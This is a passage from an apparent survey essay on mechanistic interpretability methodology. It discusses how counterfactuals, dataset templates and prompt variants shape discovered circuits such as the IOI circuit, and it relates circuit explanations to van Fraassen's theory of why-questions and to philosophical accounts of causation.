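The toy network shows that the choice of counterfactual can change a circuit, but not how often this happens in real models. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, tested it on ESM-3, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, so that the model could recover it from the other copy. They made counterfactuals by corrupting that other copy in four ways:

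- replacing each amino acid with the one most similar to it, according to BLOSUM62, a table of scores based on evolutionary substitutions
- replacing half of the amino acids with the least similar ones
- shuffling the segment
- masking the whole segment

The similar replacements gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness, and other counterfactuals largely recovered the same components plus some extra ones. Each circuit kept comparable faithfulness when the researchers evaluated it with a different counterfactual from the one they had used to find it. They concluded that the choice of counterfactual affects the size of the circuit more than it affects the underlying mechanism.

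The smaller circuits have two possible explanations. Pomerants and colleagues think that similar replacements rank the components for detecting repeats more accurately. But similar replacements also hold more fixed, since a component that responds to a whole class of similar amino acids may respond in much the same way to the original and the replacement. The smaller circuit could then be an answer to a narrower question, like the toy circuit that contains only C. The cross-tests favour the first explanation. The toy circuit recovers the full logit difference when the counterfactual repeats "Mary", but only 2 out of 3 when it uses new names, because B is missing. The small protein circuits didn't show a comparable loss.

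The agreement was weaker for individual neurons. When the researchers shuffled the segment, they found 83% of the neurons they had found with similar replacements. Among neurons that respond to biological categories, such as groups of similar amino acids, the figure was 73.5%.

We should also expect these four counterfactuals to agree, because Pomerants and colleagues designed all of them to approximate what the model would do without a repeat. They therefore correspond to nearly the same why-question, whereas the toy counterfactuals change different facts about the names. The researchers also kept only sequences where the counterfactual changed the model's prediction. Without a check of this kind, the model can even favor the right answer more on the counterfactual prompt than on the original. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) corrupted multiple-choice questions by removing the key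 cue. They scored a model by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and on one question it scored 0.17 with the cue and 0.39 without it.

Zhang and Nanda found larger changes when they compared token replacement with Gaussian noise. On the IOI task, the two methods detected different sets of heads, although all of these heads were in the published circuit. On factual recall, the layers that seemed to matter could also change substantially with the type of corruption, whichever metric they used. Token replacement and Gaussian noise remove different information, so we should expect them to agree less than four ways of destroying a repeat.

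Even so, different lists of components don't always reflect different questions or different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task where the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were and kept the task the same. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens, or only with common ones, generally helped with other tokens too. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated searches under the same condition also produced different circuits, so some of the disagreement between Zhang and Nanda's two methods could come from the search itself. Testing each set of heads under the other type of corruption, as Pomerants and colleagues did with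 their circuits, would help show how much.

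## How a task dataset limits what a circuit explains

The IOI circuit answers a question about sentences from 15 templates, but readers usually take it to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general. These are different topics, so they belong to different why-questions, and the core of the answer has to differ too. Wang and colleagues described what 26 heads do on sentences from their templates. An answer to the wider question would also have to describe what the heads do on other sentences.

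Circuit researchers mostly explain averages. A model could have an average logit difference of 3.5 on the templates and −1 on all other sentences, or the reverse, so we can't infer much about either average from the other. If each topic were instead that the model prefers the right name on every sentence the topic covers, the wider topic would imply the narrower one.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes a task such as addition as a human concept that circuit studies represent with a dataset and never define formally. *Beyond Patching* defines a task more strictly, as a distribution of inputs plus a metric. By that definition, Wang and colleagues' templates and word lists make up a different task from ordinary English sentences in which someone gives something to someone.

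### What researchers fix when they build a dataset

| What they fix | Example | What the topic then leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 15 sentence patterns for IOI | Other ways to say who gave what to whom |
| Length | Two people and one final clause | Extra people and extra clauses |
| Size of the answer | Sums in which every number is a single token | Sums with longer numbers |
| Choice of task | Only tasks that the model does well | Tasks that it does badly |
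| Choice of items | Only prompts that the model gets right | Its errors |

There are good reasons for most of these restrictions. Patching works best if the two prompts line up token by token, and a single-token answer lets researchers read the result from one set of logits. Rai and colleagues say that circuit study is "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits", which fits van Fraassen's view that a why-question presupposes that its topic is true.

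Keeping only the prompts that a model gets right can still be misleading. Imagine a model that always outputs the first name in the sentence. It gets "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" right, but gets it wrong if John comes first. If we filter out its errors, the indirect object comes first in every remaining sentence, so a circuit that copies the first name would get a perfect score as "the IOI circuit". The filter in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* probably does little harm, because GPT-2 small is nearly perfect on that dataset before filtering and the dataset has equal numbers of both name orders. With a weaker model, the same filter could determine what the circuit explains.

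### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset contains prompts that a model handles in different ways. They used four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (repeating a token that followed the same tokens earlier) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and ends with "Box D contains the". The correct next word is "key".

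They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C by

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)],

where *m* is the logit difference, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with counterfactual activations everywhere. A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and one that does no better than the counterfactual run scores 0. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

They used EAP-IG to extract three circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. One circuit came from addition prompts, one from entity-binding prompts and one from an equal mixture of the two.

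| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. The researchers got similar results with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other search methods.

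This happens because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that matters a lot for sums but not at all for boxes keeps half its score, which can be enough to rank in the top 5%. The mixed circuit is a fair answer to the question of why Llama prefers the right answers on this dataset, but it combines two explanations. Van Fraassen's test of screening off shows the problem with applying the mixed circuit to a single prompt. Once we know that the prompt is a sum, the addition circuit scores just as well as the mixed one, so the edges that serve only entity binding add nothing.

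The percentages also suggest that much of the addition circuit is unnecessary. Each circuit contains the top 5% of edges, so the mixed circuit has only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on sums.

### Variants of the same task

Prompts for a single task might also involve different mechanisms, which is a more realistic worry than mixing sums and boxes by accident. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. The variants change a prompt's complexity (two people or three), its syntax (active or passive) or its domain (names or single letters), but not the rule that determines the right answer. The researchers extracted a circuit from 600 prompts of each variant and tested it on 200 prompts of another.

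A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the researchers would expect from noise. They compared 136 pairs, counting a pair twice if it appeared in two models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
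| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs of variants, so a circuit found on one variant is poor evidence about another. But this total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. Every circuit transferred in sequence completion.

The 86 one-way cases are hard to interpret. The mechanism for one variant might include everything the other needs, as a method for adding three numbers might include one for adding two, or the two mechanisms might only partly overlap. Some of the losses are large, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who had tested only the first item would have had a very faithful "entity-binding circuit" that explained little about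 the eighth.

The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Their circuits also overlapped least, with a median Jaccard index (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit) of 0.45. The median was 0.55 for pairs where only one circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs where both did, so a researcher couldn't use overlap to distinguish these two groups.

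### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose dividing a dataset into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group. In their version, they:

1. compute every edge's attribution score separately for each prompt
2. keep, for each prompt, the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution
3. compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar points together
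4. run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

The method separates different tasks well. Given a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, none containing prompts from both tasks. It also did well on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups.

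For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The automatic rule split the prompts too finely, so the researchers had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants within a task, which someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know. The method also relies on attribution scores, so errors in those scores carry over to the groups.

Even with a perfect grouping, researchers would still have to find out what the prompts in each cluster have in common, because no one can use the topic "the prompts in cluster 3" to predict which new prompts the circuit explains. Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right given these results.

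### The same heads on new sentences

There is also evidence that a circuit can carry over to prompts its discoverers did not use. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences where its three-step algorithm should fail. One starts with John and Mary going to the store, adds "Mary was happy" and ends with "John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so removing the repeated names leaves no name to output. Another version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times.

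The table gives logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" in all three, though by less each time. The original circuit hardly gets worse and ends up with more than 2.5 times the model's score.

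Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. The original circuit has a path to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore cuts off the second "Mary", and these heads detect only the repeated "John". The rest of the circuit then suppresses "John", as usual. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. The circuit outscores the model because the ablation removes the information that makes the sentence difficult.

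Rai and colleagues' criterion would have counted this as a successful transfer, because it penalises only scores that are too low. In some of the transfers in their table, the circuit could therefore have outperformed the model for the wrong reason.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, with only 10 more edges for the second format and 20 for the third. These circuits recovered about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

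This is good evidence that the list of heads holds for a somewhat wider topic. The algorithm doesn't hold as well, because GPT-2 small can't "output the name that remains" for these sentences when no name remains. The researchers could only partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the indirect object.

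A model may use the same heads on different prompts without using them in the same way. Franco and colleagues examined the signals that reach name mover head 9.9. When the indirect object is the second name in the sentence, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. This can't work when the indirect object comes first, and the head then receives a very different signal, based on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

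The clusters that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small depend on the order of the names but show no further pattern by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits varied mainly with the wording. A researcher who used a single wording would have missed little of the variation in GPT-2 small but most of it in Pythia-160M.

### How different circuits can do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the opposite mistake, inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. Their circuits for copying rare tokens were larger than those for copying common ones, but they found no reliable sign in their tests that the two work differently.

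For example, we can apply ACDC to a model with two heads, A and B, that both copy the right token, each without needing the other. We set ACDC's threshold for the rise in KL divergence at 0.01 and have it test A first.

- With common tokens, removing A raises the divergence by 0.009, so A goes. B is now the only head that copies the token. Removing it would do a lot of damage, so it stays.
- With rare tokens, removing A raises the divergence by 0.011, so A stays. Removing B then raises it by only 0.009, so B goes.

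The two circuits share no heads, although both copy the token and the model hardly changed. The search kept one of two redundant components over the other because of a tiny difference in one score. If we ask which operation produced the output, the answer is the same for both circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing of tokens. In the six models where ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components, the circuits for the two rules differed in what they could do as well as in their edges. So the lack of a functional difference between common and rare tokens probably isn't a failure of the tests.

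The result is limited because the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also did not measure specialisation at particular token positions or within a component, and the signals that Franco and colleagues compared are differences within a component.

These results conflict less with those of Rai and colleagues than they seem to. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and every circuit transferred there. Changing how common the tokens are doesn't change the structure of the prompt, but adding a third person or asking about the eighth box does. I expect circuits to survive changes in token frequency more often than changes in structure, though two copying tasks and a small test on subject-verb agreement are not much evidence for a general rule.

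### Variation within a dataset

Before researchers ask whether a circuit explains new kinds of prompt, they need to know whether they would find the same circuit with a fresh sample of the old kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as an estimation problem. The true importance of an edge is its average effect over all the prompts that the templates could generate, which researchers can only estimate from a sample.

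An edge's effect varies a lot between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the sample of prompts changes.

They measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small and two Llama models of about a billion parameters each, on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They made new datasets by bootstrap resampling, by generating new prompts and by paraphrasing the old ones. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

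| How they changed the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues infer that the exact edges depend on the sample, while the general mechanism is more stable. That may be so, but they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so the averages for resampling and rewording cover different tasks.

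I also wouldn't infer much about mechanisms from the lowest overlaps in this study. When the researchers changed the search settings on IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit was only 0.071. But these circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits that match the model this poorly can easily differ from each other.

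Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They stress that the figure is tentative. They also distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, which would keep researchers from settling on one circuit even with unlimited data.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the unstable parts. They delete each prompt with probability *p*, run a circuit search on what is left and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in the circuit if the search selects it with a probability above a threshold τ (unrelated to the τ in ACDC), and it is out if the search rejects it with a probability above τ. They leave undecided components out of the final circuit. They then guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions hold if someone adds, deletes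 or replaces up to *r* prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

The formula comes from the probability that the random deletions remove all *r* edited prompts, in which case the search runs on the same data as before. That probability is *p*ʳ, so the edits can change a component's probability of selection by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A selection probability that started above τ stays above one half as long as *p*ʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. So no edit within this limit can move a component from in to out, although the component might still become undecided.

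Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6 for image models, which gives *r* = 1. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time would raise *r* to 59. On GPT-2 small, their certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. But on IOI prompts of a different kind from those used in the search, the certified circuit needed 49% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy.

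In an image recognition model, the ordinary circuit for "digital watch" included neurons that respond to hands and wrists, because many photographs of watches show them. Certification dropped these neurons and kept the ones that respond to watch faces. If every photograph had shown a wrist, the wrist neurons would probably have been just as stable, and certification would have kept them too. Similarly, certification can't remove a component that matters only because of something shared by all 15 IOI templates.

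### When the topic is a single prompt

Wu and Barez avoid the problem of widening by making the topic as narrow as possible. Their query circuits explain why a model gave its answer to one prompt, such as a particular medical question. They contrast these with "capability circuits", which explain a skill across a dataset.

Narrowing the topic from a dataset to a single prompt made the model's behavior harder to explain. On IOI, a capability circuit with 1,000 edges recovered roughly 65% of GPT-2 small's performance over the dataset, while a circuit of the same size for a single prompt recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute this gap to noise in the gradients, which averages out over many prompts but not within one. They also note that the scores are computed for each edge separately, so they don't capture interactions between edges.

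To solve this, they find one candidate circuit from the prompt and one from each of nine paraphrases, test all ten on the original prompt and keep the best. With this method, circuits containing 1.3% of the edges in a Llama model scored about 0.6 out of 1 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Circuits found from the original prompt alone needed about 52% of the edges to reach the same score. Averaging the edge scores over the paraphrases didn't help.

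The paraphrases here only supply candidate circuits and aren't part of the topic, so the circuit has to explain only the original prompt. However, a circuit chosen as the best of ten on one prompt may owe part of its score to luck. Wu and Barez checked for this by comparing circuits of 500 edges for one IOI prompt. The capability circuit and all the candidates shared 66 edges, which suggests that the candidates have something in common, but most of the edges in each circuit were not shared by all of them. For IOI, the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, so we can learn little about rewordings from the shared edges.

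*Beyond Patching* uses paraphrases for the opposite purpose, averaging gradients over them to find a circuit for the task rather than the prompt. It treats whatever differs between them as noise, which is reasonable if the model handles all the paraphrases in the same way. In Pythia-160M, where circuits depend on wording, some of that noise could be a difference in mechanism.

### What a wider claim requires

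To claim that the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in English, a researcher first has to say which sentences count, and then collect some that don't come from a template, for example by sampling from books. They also have to check that the model usually prefers the indirect object in these sentences, because otherwise the wider question has a false topic.

Researchers should then sort the sentences by features that might matter, such as name order, number of people and length, and test the circuit on each kind, because a single average could hide a mixture of mechanisms. They should also find a new circuit for each kind of sentence and test it on the original prompts. A score well above the full model's should count as a failure, just as a score well below it does.

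If the circuits differ, the researcher needs to know how much they would differ by chance. The researcher can measure this by repeating the search on new samples of the same kind of sentence. Differences no larger than this chance variation are not evidence of a second mechanism, and larger differences still need to be checked with the transfer test.

Finally, the researcher has to check what the heads do. To claim only that these heads matter, the researcher needs to show that ablating them has a similar effect on the new sentences. If the claim is that GPT-2 small removes repeated names and outputs the one that remains, the heads must also do this on the new sentences, and Nainani and colleagues have already found sentences where they can't. The researcher could then keep the list of heads for the wider topic and limit the claim about the algorithm to sentences in which only one name is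 repeated.

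## What kind of fact counts as an answer

A list of attention heads and an algorithm are different kinds of answer, even when researchers offer both to explain why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John". In van Fraassen's terms, they answer questions with different relevance relations (R).

### Four answers to the same contrast

Suppose someone asks why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" rather than "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They might want any of these answers:

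| Kind of reason | Answer | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", so they copy "Mary". | Replace the heads' activations |
| Algorithm | The model discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. | Change what one step passes on, and check that later steps respond as the algorithm predicts |
| Training | People in the training text rarely give things to themselves, so training penalised a preference for the repeated name. | Train the model again on altered text |
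| Prompt | "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. | Change the names |

The training answer is only a plausible guess. Wang and colleagues gathered evidence for the other three.

All four answers can be true together, and none makes the others redundant, even when one screens off another. GPT-2 small computes its logits deterministically from its weights and the prompt. Once we know the weights, we learn nothing more from the training text about which name the model favours here, so the weights screen off the training text. Likewise, the final residual stream screens off every head and every word of the prompt. Van Fraassen didn't count screening off against answers of a different kind, or against earlier states of a deterministic process. If it always counted against an answer, the only good answer would be a list of numbers from the end of the network.

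The four answers still constrain each other, because they describe the same model. If the heads always copied the first name in the sentence, GPT-2 small could not be discarding the repeated one. But evidence for one answer doesn't necessarily support another. On Nainani and colleagues' sentences with two repeated names, the list of heads still applied but the three-step algorithm didn't.

### Limits on the relevance relation

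Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that an unrestricted relevance relation R lets any true proposition explain any other. The objection also applies to circuit explanations. Suppose the topic is that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", and R is a relation that only one fact bears to it, that OpenAI released the model in 2019. The release date is then the core of the only direct answer. Van Fraassen could reply that the date doesn't favour "Mary" over "John". But the core could instead be "OpenAI released the model in 2019 and it prefers 'Mary' to 'John'". This implies the topic, so it gets the highest marks for favouring it.

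Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, presents the objection as a dilemma. Either van Fraassen's conditions are so lax that explanation becomes trivial, or he has to add realist conditions, such as a requirement to cite real causes. Cani replies that the objection misunderstands how context works in the theory. Circuit researchers can also accept a causal condition, requiring that an answer cite something inside the network and that changing it changes the metric. This excludes the release date without committing them to the view that all explanation is causal.

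In 2020, *Explanation from Specification* turned van Fraassen's theory into a design for explainable machine learning that leaves the choice of R to the user. The user specifies what kind of explanation they want, and a designer then writes a program that produces such explanations, or shows that this isn't possible. In one example, a network classifies molecules and R is the subgraph relation, so an answer has to be a part of the molecule. An existing method looks for a small part that carries a lot of information about the network's output. This answer is about the input, like the repeated "John", and not about the network's components. The design also simplifies the contrast to "this output and not something else", whereas circuit researchers often choose a specific foil.

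*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* instead fixes the kind of reason for a whole field. Each of its four conditions rules something out:

- **Model-level** explanations are about the network's output probabilities. They exclude facts about the larger system that turns these into text, such as "the chatbot always picks the most probable token".
- **Ontic** explanations cite things that really exist. They exclude idealisations that help people predict a model's behaviour but may not correspond to anything in it.
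- **Causal-mechanistic** explanations trace how the parts interact, step by step. They exclude correlations, general laws ("all metals expand when heated") and purposes ("the heart exists to pump blood").
- **Falsifiable** explanations are ones that some possible observation could show to be wrong.

The answers that cite the heads and the algorithm can meet these conditions. "John occurs twice" doesn't, because it leaves out everything between the prompt and the logits. The training answer is harder to classify. A detailed account of how training adjusted the weights would be causal, but it would explain where the mechanism came from, and model-level explanations are limited to the network in isolation. The nearest case in the paper is Vikrant Varma and colleagues' (2023) account of how networks come to generalise during training, which appeals to the efficiency of different circuits. The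 paper classes this account as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised metric, but that reason wouldn't exclude every explanation that cites training.

The definition requires a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. The IOI circuit has gaps, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running without explaining what they do. The paper also requires an explanation to match the model's internal activations as well as its outputs. If an algorithm has several stages, the values it predicts at each stage should be close to the model's activations at the corresponding layer.

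The definition also lets in too much. Every run of a network has a complete trace, a record of each calculation from the prompt to the logits. The trace is causal and has no gaps. It also implies that "Mary" has the higher logit, so by van Fraassen's standard it favours the topic as strongly as possible. But for GPT-2 small it contains more than a hundred million multiplications, and nobody could learn from it why "Mary" has the higher logit. The paper says that such traces are usually poor explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating. A usable R therefore has to limit the level of detail as well as the kind of fact. The paper accepts that the right level depends on what people want to do with the explanation. It also says that the excluded kinds of explanation may be useful, and that the definition is only meant to keep them distinct from mechanistic interpretability.

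### Causes that patching can miss

Even if R has to be causal, researchers must still choose which causal relation they want. Patching measures counterfactual dependence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes the definition from the philosopher David Lewis: an event E depends on an event C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C didn't. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for C to be a cause of E, but not necessary.

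One problem is redundancy. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and either rock alone would have broken it. The breaking depends on neither throw, yet it would be odd to say that neither throw broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption. Mueller treats the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption.

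A backup head can mislead researchers. Suppose a network has a name mover head, N, that adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and a backup head, B, that adds nothing while N is active but adds 2.5 if N is inactive.

| Intervention on the original prompt | N adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate N | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
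| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate N and hold B at its original output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating head N alone has an effect of 0.5, and ablating head B alone has none. A search that keeps only heads with an effect of at least 1 would miss both, although the whole preference comes from them.

Mueller writes that simple ablation finds the first cause and misses the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates weakly enough or researchers stop it from compensating. Wang and colleagues prevented compensation with path patching (the last row of the table), so the name movers stood out.

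Denoising doesn't find B either. Suppose the counterfactual prompt has three different names and neither head is active on it. Copying N's original output into that run raises the logit difference from 0 to 3. Copying B's original output does nothing, because N kept B inactive on the original prompt. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components. This would reveal B, since its active output would raise the difference to 2.5. But researchers would first need to know B's active output, which they could get from a run with N ablated.

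Whether B belongs in the answer depends on R. N alone produced the preference on this prompt, so B isn't needed to explain what produced it. But an account of which features of the network secure the preference, including those that didn't act this time, should include both. The IOI circuit includes both name movers and backup heads, so it combines answers to these two questions to the extent that the backups are idle on ordinary prompts.

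Mueller also warns about simultaneously redundant components. Two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one has little effect on it. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated this in a large language model. Components that contribute to the same effect usually do so additively, so patching can detect each of them.

The other problem is that counterfactual dependence can hold at each link of a chain without holding between the first event and the last. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

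The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that head E subtracts 2 from the logit difference and also activates head F, which adds 2, and that the rest of the network adds 3. Ablating F lowers the difference from 3 to 1. Ablating E leaves it at 3, because this removes both E's −2 and F's +2. The output depends on F, and F depends on E, but the output doesn't depend on E. It would if every path from E to the output ran through F and E could give F any value that F can take. Mueller thinks that single heads and neurons will seldom meet such conditions, because there are usually many other paths around them.

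A search that keeps only components that affect the output would keep F and drop E, leaving F's activity unexplained. Mueller found a real case in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to this feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's own activation as the metric. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

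In van Fraassen's terms, Mueller changed the topic by asking why this feature is active instead of why the model predicts "4" after three numbered items. Facts that the first search had treated as irrelevant answered the new question. But if researchers did this for every component, the circuit would soon become too large to understand. Even this circuit included features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the kind of text that Mueller used.

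### Stating what the evidence can identify

Researchers can at least be explicit about which relation they have measured. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask them to state three things:

- the **estimand**, which is the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly
- the **intervention class**, which is the set of changes to the model that they would need to make to estimate it
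- the **equivalence class**, which is the set of hypotheses that their evidence can't tell apart.

For the network with the backup head, the estimand might be the change in the logit difference when we ablate N, and the intervention class might be ablating one head at a time. We would observe logit differences of 3 with no ablation, 2.5 without N and 3 without B. On a rival hypothesis, N adds only 0.5, B does nothing, and an MLP layer that we don't ablate adds the other 2.5. This hypothesis predicts the same results, so the two hypotheses are in the same equivalence class until we widen the intervention class. If we ablate N and B together, the rival hypothesis predicts a difference of 2.5, and the backup hypothesis predicts 0.

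Joshi and colleagues also sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Associational questions are about what goes together, interventional ones about what happens when we change something, and counterfactual ones about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at a higher level. For example, if patching head 9.6 changes the model's answers, researchers can say that the head affects IOI on the prompts they tested, but not that it is "the" IOI mechanism.

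One study classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. This estimate is rough because language models did most of the classifying. The scheme also counts verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, which the researchers who used them may not have intended.

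Joshi and colleagues may be too cautious about counterfactual claims for circuits. They hold that patching alone can't show what a model would have output on a particular prompt, because this requires a structural model of the hidden factors behind the run. For heads and neurons, the network itself is such a model. As Mueller notes, its computation graph fully determines the output for any input. Researchers can keep the prompt and weights fixed, change one activation and run the rest of the network again. The caution makes more sense for a claim about a concept such as honesty, because such a claim assumes that the network contains a variable for honesty, which is itself a hypothesis.

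Their scheme and van Fraassen's triple overlap, but each makes explicit some things that the other doesn't.

| | Van Fraassen's triple | Joshi and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | A topic, which the question takes to be true | A quantity to estimate |
| Alternatives | Listed in the contrast class | Implicit in the output metric and the baseline |
| Kind of reason | Any kind, including purposes and training history | Associations, or effects of changing prompts, activations, representations or weights |
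| Rival explanations | Compared by probability, favouring and screening off | Grouped by whether the evidence can separate them |

The equivalence class is the most useful addition. Under van Fraassen's theory, we should prefer the more probable of two answers, but the theory has no step for asking which rivals our experiments could have ruled out, so the hypothesis about the MLP layer is easy to overlook.

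Joshi and colleagues come closest to a contrast class when they discuss feature labels. A feature might seem to represent honesty because it is active on honest examples and inactive on dishonest ones. But if the honest examples are also more formal, the label "formality" fits equally well. They therefore suggest recording the set of contrasting examples along with the label. They cite van Fraassen for his empiricism, not for his theory of why-questions.

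Their scheme has no counterpart to a presupposition. The effect of ablating N has a definite value even on a sentence where the network favours "John". Researchers could estimate that effect correctly and report it as part of the reason why the network favours "Mary", without noticing that the network favours "John" on that sentence.

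## False presuppositions in questions about network internals

Before looking for reasons, researchers should check that the topic of their why-question is true, that no foil is also true, and that some fact of the requested kind exists. If a check fails, they should give a corrective answer, which means denying the false presupposition. It helps to add what is true instead, so that the asker can improve the question.

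### When the model prefers the foil

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, state that a logit difference doesn't depend on the model being right. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. They replace one or more experts and predict the change in the logit difference, which is the reference answer's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. They did not filter their 158 test questions by whether the models could answer them, and note that "correctness is not required to define the intervention effect".

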